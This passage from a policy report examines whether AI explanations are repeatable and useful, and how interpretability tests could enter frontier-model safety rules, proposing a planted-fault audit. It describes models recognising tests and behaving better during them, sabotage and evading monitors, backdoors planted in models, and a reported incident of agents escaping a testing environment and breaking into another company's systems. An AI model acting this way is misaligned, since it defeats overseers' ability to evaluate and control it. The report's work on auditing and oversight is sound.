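N is the number of analyses that produced a statement, and n is the number that produced a particular statement. If six of ten analyses produce one statement, three produce a second and one produces a third, then F = 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.6.

In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts, mainly in the late layers. Two analysts could follow published practice and give an authority contradictory accounts of the same model.

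Mahale also proposes a criterion for deciding whether a statement is dependable enough to file:

π* ≥ 1 − α

π* is the share of analyses that support the commonest statement, and α is the share of dissent that the authority will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. The result of 41.1% is far too low for that, and even further below what stricter tolerances of 10% or 5% would require.

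A standard that specified the metric would not be enough, because it would only reduce the flip rate to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other choices would leave the rate above 70%. The random sample of prompts made little difference.

The size of the circuit mattered more than any of the seven choices. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Much of the headline flip rate therefore comes from the threshold rules, which selected anything from 10 to 10,000 connections. A standard could specify the size, but if the size were poorly chosen, the explanations would agree without being informative. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, and so did random selections of that many connections, because selections that large involved every part of the model. Among circuits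 with between 10 and 2,000 connections, the flip rate at a given size ranged from 34% to 58%.

Comparing circuits of equal size also gives a fairer view of the method. At equal sizes, the statements from discovered circuits flipped in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random selections of connections, so the discovered circuits do carry some information about the model.

To test whether different circuits might be equivalent ways of reaching the same answers, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Equivalent circuits would succeed and fail on the same examples, but the agreement between these was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

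The study covers one small model and one task, and has one author. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The surviving analyses are unbalanced, because 52% used a metric that was meant to account for a quarter. The flip rate also weights every combination of choices equally, whereas real analysts would probably favour a few popular settings and so agree more often.

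But analysts do disagree in practice. Lan and colleagues describe two published studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

Mahale's criterion is likely to be more useful than the exact flip rate. An authority could apply it by counting how many reasonable settings led to the same statement, without deciding which settings were correct. If suppliers chose the settings themselves, they could easily abuse the criterion by leaving out those that led to a different statement. They could also write a statement too vague for any analysis to contradict. A high score would show only that the analyses agreed, so an authority would still need to test the statement against the model's behaviour.

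### Finding the information without correcting the error

Even when analysts agree and their findings about the inside of a model are accurate, they may be unable to fix its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 medical cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available language model, recognised 65 of the hazards, or 45%.

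The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity, and it separated hazardous from harmless cases with a near-perfect AUC of 0.982. The model apparently had internal information that could have revealed most of the hazards it missed, but that information did not reach its answers.

They tried four ways of using internal information to correct the answers. One involved a second model, Steerling-8B, whose developers had built in about 34,000 medical concepts that users can adjust. The table shows the main result for each method. For the last two, this is the result at the highest strength tested.

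| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Boost hazard-related features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift activity in the layer where a test of hazard-related words best separated detected from missed hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shift activity in the layer where the probe worked best | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

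Adjusting randomly chosen concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards, so the medical meaning of the concepts did not help. In the sparse autoencoder, 3,695 features were associated with hazards, but boosting the 20 strongest changed none of these results. The best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

Both figures behind this gap should be read with caution. Basu and colleagues scored the model's answers with a keyword-matching program, which failed to count many answers that recommended urgent action in other words. A better program raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, or about 105 of the 144 hazards. The model had therefore probably detected roughly 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed. They note that the fault affected results both with and without steering, but it still makes the number of corrections hard to interpret.

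The probe's score may also be too high. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. A probe that only recognised this difference in writing style would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe did much better, but writing style may account for some of its success.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with AI agents. Researchers tried to change an agent's next action by adjusting its internal activity near the end of its reasoning. An adjustment they had linked to a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random adjustment of the same size. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 words or word fragments with activity from another case produced the intended action in 20.8% of pairs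 of cases, but this method requires much less understanding of what the activity means.

These results count against using interpretability to change a model's internal activity while it runs. Basu and colleagues suggest instead using the probe to flag cases where its result differs from the model's, so that a nurse or doctor can review them. That would use the information without repairing the model. A hospital would first have to test the probe on new messages from real patients, where hazards are much rarer.

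### Making explanations auditable and useful

Orgad and colleagues accept that much interpretability research has had little practical effect, but they do not think this is inevitable. In one case they cite, researchers estimated how each training example had influenced a robot's behaviour and removed the harmful ones. The robot then matched the best results of the time with 33% of the original training data. Basu and colleagues did not test this approach of correcting a model through its training data.

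Orgad and colleagues propose judging a method by the decisions it makes possible. The method should beat simpler techniques, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further, and work across different settings and random seeds. It should fix the intended problem without damaging the model's other abilities, and its explanations should be useful to their intended audience. By this standard, correcting 19 errors and creating 4 is a modest start, and a developer would want to know whether further training could do better.

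Lan and colleagues are more concerned with whether anyone can check the findings. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments that do not fit a conventional paper. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and a record would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an experiment failed to replicate, readers could see which claims depended on it.

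The paper points to biology and medicine as encouraging examples, since shared standards there help researchers report experiments and grade evidence. It also warns that a study could pass a checklist and still be wrong, and that nobody should trust the new system until people have tested and refined it. The paper is a proposal and deliberately leaves the specific guidelines for later.

Mahale presents the filing criterion as an answer to this call for auditing standards, and the two ideas would work better together. The criterion needs a list of reasonable settings, which a supplier should not write. Guidelines from independent researchers could list the settings and explain why each one belongs there.

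A buyer who cannot wait for such guidelines could pay two analysts to explain the same model without seeing each other's work. Each would write down what the model relies on and predict how its output would change in 50 altered cases. The buyer could then compare the two accounts to test repeatability, and check the predictions against the model's actual outputs to test faithfulness. To test usefulness, the buyer could ask the supplier to repair one known fault using the explanations, then count the errors on cases that neither the supplier nor the analysts had seen.

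## Why the requirements go unmet

Few buyers or regulators appear to test explanations this thoroughly, and people who study the problem disagree about why. Some blame the technology, while others blame vague requirements, misplaced rewards or weak enforcement. Each view leads to a different expectation about where requirements should fail.

| What is missing | The argument | What should follow if it is right |
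|---|---|---|
| Technique | The best models for the job are too complex to read, and no method explains complex models faithfully, so no supplier can comply | Requirements fail wherever the model is complex, however well officials word and enforce them |
| Definition | Nobody can meet or check a requirement that leaves out who must understand what, and most requirements do | Requirements with an exact test succeed or fail visibly, while vague ones produce paperwork |
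| Incentive | Suppliers work on whatever wins the sale. Accuracy and price win it, and buyers judge explanations by how they look | Explanations improve once a real measure of understanding affects payment |
| Enforcement | Suppliers comply when someone checks, but buyers and regulators lack the access, the skill or the will to reject a product | Clear requirements go unmet until somebody inspects |

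### How the arguments fit the cases

Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the black box in every respect would be a readable version of the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still describe the wrong calculation. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Because their model used race, they accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so one model can reproduce another's scores from different inputs.

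Mahale's contradictory accounts of GPT-2 small fit the view that requirements go unmet because the technique to meet them doesn't exist. FinRegLab's study counts against this view, because some commercial tools reliably found the inputs that mattered in complex credit models. The Idaho benefits formula also counts against it, because officials withheld the formula as a trade secret. The view is most convincing when a requirement asks for a full account of a complex model. It is weaker for a narrow question, such as whether a smaller debt would have changed a refusal, because an evaluator can rerun the model with the smaller debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person, since clearing $1,000 of debt may be easy for one borrower but impossible for another.

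*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with information about its robustness and validity, and with instructions for interpreting it. This could stop users from reading too much into an explanation, but it would not fix an unfaithful one.

The complaint about definitions dates back to at least 2016, when *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* objected that many papers called models interpretable without further argument. It also found that people wanted interpretability for varied and sometimes conflicting reasons. The EU AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" fits this diagnosis. FICO's contest fits too, because its scoring formula was exact and produced an entry that clearly met it. New York's hiring law does not fit, because it defines its ratio precisely and researchers still found few published audits.

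A requirement can also be precisely defined but set too high for any product to meet. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends working out how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing whether it does. Suppose fraud examiners decide 88% of cases correctly without explanations, and someone who made perfect use of the explanations would decide 92% correctly. No product could then meet a requirement to improve accuracy by ten percentage points.

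Suppliers may also have reasons to prefer black boxes. Rudin points out that a company that charges per prediction could lose its income if customers switched to a short list of free rules. The company also doesn't suffer when an error in its score keeps someone in prison. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she adds that readable models are still harder to sell.

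The GovAI Coalition's fact sheets fit this account, since vendors gave answers with little detail when officials mainly checked for completeness. But it does not fully explain the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which students whose grades depended on compliance still wrote explanations that were too technical for patients. The premise about price also lacks direct evidence, because the contracts Kim and Kesari studied show what agencies signed but not whether they had turned down a more explainable bid.

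Buyers do have good reason not to judge explanations by appearance. Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

Weak enforcement best explains what happened in New York, where state auditors found many potential violations that the city had missed. Access and skill are a problem for medical regulators too. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, they infer reliability mainly from performance tests and development documents, without understanding how a product reaches its conclusions. But weak enforcement cannot explain the failures in TrojAI. Its testers had the models, the answers and years of funding, and detectors still missed subtler trojans.

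These explanations are compatible, and solving one problem can expose another. New York provided a definition but not enough inspection. Nahar and colleagues gave students a policy and a reason to follow it, but the students still lacked the skill to do so. For scoring systems that use ordinary records, a lack of suitable techniques is probably the least important cause, since readable models and simple reruns are often available. That lack matters much more for language models.

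### Requiring a readable model

Rudin rejects the assumption that an accurate model for a high-stakes decision has to be a black box. Her argument has three premises:

1. When the inputs already mean something to people, such as age or missed payments, readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
2. Post-hoc explanations of black boxes are partly wrong, or leave out too much to be useful.
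3. People can find and correct faults more easily in a model they can read.

She concludes that organisations should not use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate readable model exists.

The FICO results support the first premise, and so does a comparison with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

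Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this should happen often. Two borrowers can have identical records, yet one loses a job and defaults. No model can tell them apart from the records, and statisticians call this kind of unpredictability noise. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
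2. Complex models therefore do worse on new cases, because they have fitted accidents in the training data.
3. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.
4. Simple models can often approximate complicated ones, so a large set of good models probably includes a simple one.

She calls the set of good models a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. The argument makes a simple, accurate model likely, but somebody still has to find it, which can take a lot of computing and expert time. The program that found the three rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

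share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the extra error that the analyst will accept to remove one rule. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 33% of cases and a list of eight misclassifies 31%. The program adds λ for each rule to the error rate and picks the list with the lower total. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.36 and 0.39, so it picks the shorter list. With λ = 0.002, they are 0.336 and 0.326, so it picks the longer one. A buyer could state λ in a tender, so that bidders would know how much accuracy it would give up for each rule removed.

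Rudin's work on New York City's power grid supports the third premise. Her team predicted which manholes might catch fire or explode, and the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the simple models noticed problems in the data, and fixing them improved accuracy more than switching algorithms had.

But users of a readable model may still miss its mistakes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it was a black box. The two results are compatible because the engineers were helping to improve a model over a long project, while a user with a single case may trust a formula that looks sensible. The third premise is therefore more likely to hold for developers and auditors than for users.

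Others have doubted the first premise. *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a post on the blog skeptric, objects that most of the evidence comes from Rudin's own research and that readable models do not generally win machine-learning competitions. It also says, incorrectly, that they did not win FICO's contest, in which IBM's two rules took first prize. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) also favors models that people can read directly, but says that combining readability with accuracy remains a challenge for medical images and other data with very many variables.

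The argument is weakest for images and language. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields, and says that noise explains the difference. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't depend on chance, so a more complex model can keep improving where a loan model cannot. Her colleagues have built image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

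Her team has also studied a black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports that the team found the black box relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They then used those differences to build a much simpler model that performed nearly as well. A screening programme would need to know how many more cancers the simpler model would miss.

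Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that "we currently have no idea how" to make large language models interpretable, because researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. A rule that bans black boxes only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists would therefore still allow most chatbots.

Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. Buyers could easily add this to a tender. A supplier might put little effort into the readable model, although Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage that. Where privacy allows, a buyer could also release the data, as FICO did, and let others try to build a readable model.

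### Requiring proof of performance instead

Other critics think interpretability is the wrong thing to demand. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls one such position in medicine the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less it needs explaining. Three versions of the criticism rest on different premises.

Maya Krishnan makes the most general argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those aims, so a requirement should name the aim. An account of what caused an output also may not justify it. In a passage quoted by Pedeferri (2021), in a paper of the same title, Krishnan compares this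 to asking someone for their reasons and hearing "how their neurons are firing". She does not claim that her case for abandoning the concept is decisive.

Alex John London bases his version of the argument on medical practice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, describe him as a leading figure on this side of the debate. London argues that doctors often have incomplete knowledge of causes, so they already rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Careful trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. A less accurate diagnostic tool can harm patients, so a hospital should not choose one merely because it is easier to understand.

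Marzyeh Ghassemi worries that explanations can mislead the people who use them. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that she and her colleagues think explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not judge a single case, because users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible. Her own research found that medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, yet the advice influenced them as much as it influenced novices. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that she wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and auditors to use explanations to look for bias. Her argument is therefore against showing explanations at the bedside, and it still allows for interpretability in audits.

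Recent writers have not settled the argument. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that people should judge a model by its effects, and an explanation by whether it led to better decisions. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on medical AI and found no consensus and no trend over time. They find the case against unexplained systems compelling when the system acts on its own, but not when it advises a clinician.

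Michigan's MiDAS system partly supports this position, because staff could have exposed its false fraud accusations by checking a random sample. But New York's hiring law requires outcomes to be measured directly, much as Krishnan recommends, and enforcement was still weak.

The main reply is that performance tests miss faults nobody thought to test for. Rudin cites a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. That shortcut may also work on a hospital's own X-rays, in which case testing the network on more of them will not reveal the problem.

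Rare faults are also hard to detect. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a test on 2,000 randomly chosen patients has a 13.5% chance of including no affected patients (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). A typical test would include two. Even if the model got both wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

A good result may not transfer to another hospital either. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy that surpassed expert eye doctors during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They answer that clinicians can compare their patients with the people in the training data, and that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis. That comparison helps with known differences, such as age, but people may not think to record lighting.

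Cinà and colleagues argue that developers can use both explanation and validation. Because clinical trials are slow and expensive, developers could first use explanations to reject implausible models. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could reveal faulty mechanisms behind good test scores. They say this requires methods that produce reproducible and falsifiable claims. Mahale's analyses did not meet that standard.

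The reply therefore shows that evaluators need to search for unexpected faults, but not that interpretability is the best way to find them. In AuditBench, the most successful tools did not examine the model's internals. The case for explanation is stronger when a person has a right to contest a decision. A refused borrower may need to know that the lender counted a debt she has already repaid, and she can't learn that from proof that the model is accurate for most borrowers.

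### What better wording could change

Requirement writers could remove the problem of definition by naming the user, the task, the comparison and the pass mark, although they may need a pilot study to choose a realistic pass mark.

A buyer could only partly improve suppliers' incentives. It can withhold payment until users pass a test, or make bidders report the accuracy of a readable alternative. But a supplier that earns more by selling a secret product elsewhere may decide not to bid.

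Wording can also solve enforcement problems caused by lack of access. A contract or statute can give an evaluator the right to rerun the model, require the supplier to keep old versions, and set aside money for testing. But it can't make an inspector competent or make an agency reject a late system it urgently needs.

If no technique exists to meet a requirement, its drafters can only reword it so that it doesn't need one, by asking a narrower question or requiring a model whose workings people can read. An agency that needs a complete and faithful account of every decision cannot yet get one from a large language model, so it would have to use a simpler system or leave those decisions to its staff.

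## Whether these tests could serve in safety requirements for frontier models

Regulators of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, can't fall back on a simpler system, because no readable model can do the same work. They also need more than the reasons for one decision, which is what a borrower refused a loan wants. They need to know whether a model has harmful behaviour that its developer has missed, either because nobody tested for it or because the model behaves well only during tests.

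### What the rules ask for now

None of the main rules for frontier models requires developers to test a model's internals against a pass mark. The European Union comes closest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the code is voluntary. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

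A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on sale. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable in safety to an existing one or the developer has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators should get. It can include activations (the numbers a network produces internally as it processes an input), gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output), and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may therefore look inside a model, but the code does not specify any internal finding that would stop its release.

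The code also covers the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. It lists these steps becoming harder for people to read as an example of a change to report to the AI Office, but it doesn't set a minimum level of legibility. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

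California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on reports of serious incidents and published safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires evidence from a model's internals. Three states had passed laws of this kind by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

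A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the closely related parts of those state laws. It has sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office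 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the whole bill, does not mention interpretability.

A test of internals could still be adopted without changing the bill. A verifier could propose one in the plan of metrics and methods it must submit to get a licence. The licensing official could make one a minimum requirement for assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could also publish one as a method for judging imminent catastrophic risk, and would then have to apply it before making the finding on which a final order to suspend a model is based.

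Failing such a test would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not require it to follow them. Later regulations could. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

An earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, did mention interpretability. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists interpretability among the subjects on which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write voluntary guidelines.

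The companies' own frameworks have mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned to watch for deceptive models by monitoring their written reasoning. It left the question of how to safeguard against models that could evade this monitoring to further research. Once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. That argument could include interpretability evidence, but the policy set no test for such evidence.

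ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". An American developer whose release is blocked this way cannot know whether evidence from the model's internals would help its case.

### How developers use interpretability

Developers have begun to use interpretability in safety assessments, though no law requires it. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that evaluators used "white-box steering" in alignment evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. White-box steering uses access to a model's internals to change its activations while it runs.

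Steering can help with a problem called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In principle, evaluators can look for this in four steps:

1. They collect the model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on similar prompts that look like ordinary use.
2. They calculate the average difference between the two sets, which may correspond to the model's recognition of a test.
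3. They run a safety test while subtracting that difference from the activations.
4. They compare the model's behaviour with and without the change.

Suppose a model sabotages a task in 1 of 200 ordinary trials but in 14 of 200 trials with the change. The rate in ordinary trials would be poor evidence of how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. But the change might have damaged the model's judgement in some unrelated way, so evaluators should also try random changes of the same size. In medical experiments by Basu and colleagues, adjusting random concepts corrected more missed hazards than adjusting the relevant ones.

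A developer that publishes such results in a system card, the safety report released with a model, chooses which experiments to run and how much to disclose. Other companies can rely on different evidence. In its October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google says its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to induce it to. This behavioural evidence is less reliable if the model can recognise the tests.

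### What outside auditors can see

The inquiry into a 2026 security breach shows how little access outsiders can get. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

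Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors need more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says the top two are not yet feasible.

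Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it had, and how large the probe was. In one task, the probe had to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the text of the reply. Higher levels added the word probabilities and then the model's internal layers, one at a time.

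Access to a single internal layer was crucial for lie detection, and access to further layers mattered much less. More queries and larger probes helped modestly. When the probe's training examples didn't include the kind of lie being tested, more access did not always help, though a larger probe did.

In another task, the probe had to detect a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to internals was decisive here, though the researchers used small classifiers, not language models. The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access to internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently.

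A regulator could use these results to limit how much access it demands. An auditor looking for deception probably needs some access to a model's internals but may not need every layer, so a company could protect some of its secrets. However, the lie-detection probes needed labelled examples of lies, and an auditor looking for unforeseen behaviour doesn't have labelled examples of it.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Apollo expects that without this access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support the case for access, but they don't show that an auditor with access will find a hidden objective in a frontier model.

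### The operational definitions applied to frontier models

None of the six operational definitions in earlier sections was designed for use in safety requirements for frontier models. The table shows, for each, whether it addresses hidden or unforeseen behaviour, whether evaluators could measure it on such a model, and how an unsafe model could still pass.

| Definition | Does it address the worry? | Can evaluators measure it? | How could an unsafe model pass? |
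|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation helps a user | Partly, if the user's job is to catch misconduct | Yes, on selected tasks | It misbehaves only outside those tasks |
| The explanation earns a high score from judges | Very little | Only for narrow predictions, such as whether the model will refuse a request | It is predictable in the test and harmful elsewhere |
| Investigators find planted faults | Yes, for faults similar to the planted ones | Yes, on altered copies of the model | It has a fault of another kind |
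| The developer supplies documents | Very little | Yes, but the check covers mainly whether the documents exist | Its developer honestly describes everything except the fault nobody found |
| The developer gives reasons for a decision | Mainly after something has gone wrong | Yes, if evaluators can rerun the case | Its other decisions have different causes |
| Independent analyses agree | Indirectly, by showing which accounts are stable | Not yet shown on a frontier model | The analyses all miss the same fault |

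DARPA's criterion, that an explanation should help the user, would be more relevant if the user were a safety reviewer. For example, 40 reviewers could each read the records of 50 tasks by an AI agent that committed sabotage in five of them. If reviewers with explanations caught 80% of the sabotage and those without caught 50%, the explanations would be useful for oversight. The result would be little evidence about sabotage that leaves no trace in the records.

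A prediction test like FICO's could miss harmful behaviour even on a narrow question. A reviewer might correctly predict that the model will refuse 100 plainly worded requests for help with a weapon, but the model may still help an attacker who words the request as part of a chemistry lesson.

Documents are easy to require, and they give a regulator something to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a developer from knowingly making false statements about the subjects its transparency report must cover. The bill rightly exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, because a developer cannot disclose what it does not know. Developers often do not know about a model's hidden behaviour.

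Reasons like those lenders must give could help after an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups, and the developer says it misread an instruction to "clear old files". An evaluator could reword the instruction and run the same task 100 times. If the agent still deletes the backups, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. But this test is possible only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

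Regulators could sensibly require any claim that a developer files about a model's internal workings to be repeatable. They could use Mahale's criterion, which requires most reasonable analyses to support the same statement. This would exclude claims that depend on one analyst's settings, but it would not show that the remaining claims are true or important.

Tests with planted faults address the worry most directly, because investigators must find behaviour that someone has hidden. But these tests measure the people and tools that inspect a model, not the model the developer wants to release.

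### A specimen requirement

A regulator could turn the planted-fault test into a requirement for the largest developers. In this invented version, an independent verifier runs the test and the developer's own safety team does the investigating:

1. The verifier makes 120 altered copies of the developer's model. It plants a different hidden behaviour in each of 59 copies and gives the other 61 similar extra training on harmless material. It uses several planting methods, confirms that each behaviour occurs, and trains the copies not to reveal it.
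2. For each copy, three investigators have three days. They use the same tools that they will use on the model intended for release, and they don't know how many copies are faulty.
3. The investigators submit one report for each copy, stating whether it has a hidden behaviour, what the behaviour is and when it occurs.
4. To pass, they must correctly identify all 59 behaviours and wrongly report a planted behaviour in no more than two of the 61 other copies.
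5. A second group investigates the same copies without access to the model's internals, to show how much the interpretability tools contribute.
6. The first group then investigates the model intended for release. The developer must report every serious fault it finds and show that it has dealt with each one before release.
7. The developer must disclose every attempt at the test. Each new attempt uses new behaviours.

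The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If the investigators' true detection rate were only 95%, the probability that they would find every fault in *n* independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ. The regulator wants this to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Showing at least 95% detection with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a miss, because investigators with a detection rate below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049). At the same confidence, showing 90% detection would take 29 such trials, and showing 99% would take 299.

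The limit on false alarms follows the same reasoning. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, the chance of two or fewer false alarms in 61 copies would be about 4.9%.

A perfect result is a hard standard, even for very good investigators.

| True detection rate | Chance of finding all 59 faults |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 98% | 30% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

A team that finds 99% of faults would fail almost half the time. The regulator could instead allow one miss in 93 trials, which gives the same 95% confidence. That team would then pass this part of the test about 76% of the time, but the verifier would have to prepare 34 more faulty copies.

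The ban on undisclosed attempts also matters. A team with a detection rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of finding all 59 faults on each attempt. If the developer could try ten times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one perfect result would be 39%.

Present methods seem far from this standard. In AuditBench, the AI investigator with the best set of tools found 58% of the planted behaviours, even with ten guesses each time. At that rate, it would have about a 7% chance of finding even the first five faults in a row. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

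The cost would be small for a company large enough to be covered by the FRONTIER Act. At an assumed $1,500 per person per day, investigators' time would cost 120 copies × 3 people × 3 days × $1,500 = $1.62 million. The comparison group would double this to $3.24 million, or about 0.03% of the bill's $10 billion spending threshold. The altered copies and the verifier's own work would add to the total. Twelve teams could finish the first investigation in 30 working days.

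### What passing would establish

A pass would be good evidence that this team, with these tools and this much time, can find at least 95% of faults like those the verifier planted. Few developers can now offer such evidence about their investigations. But the claim is limited in several ways because it covers only faults like the planted ones.

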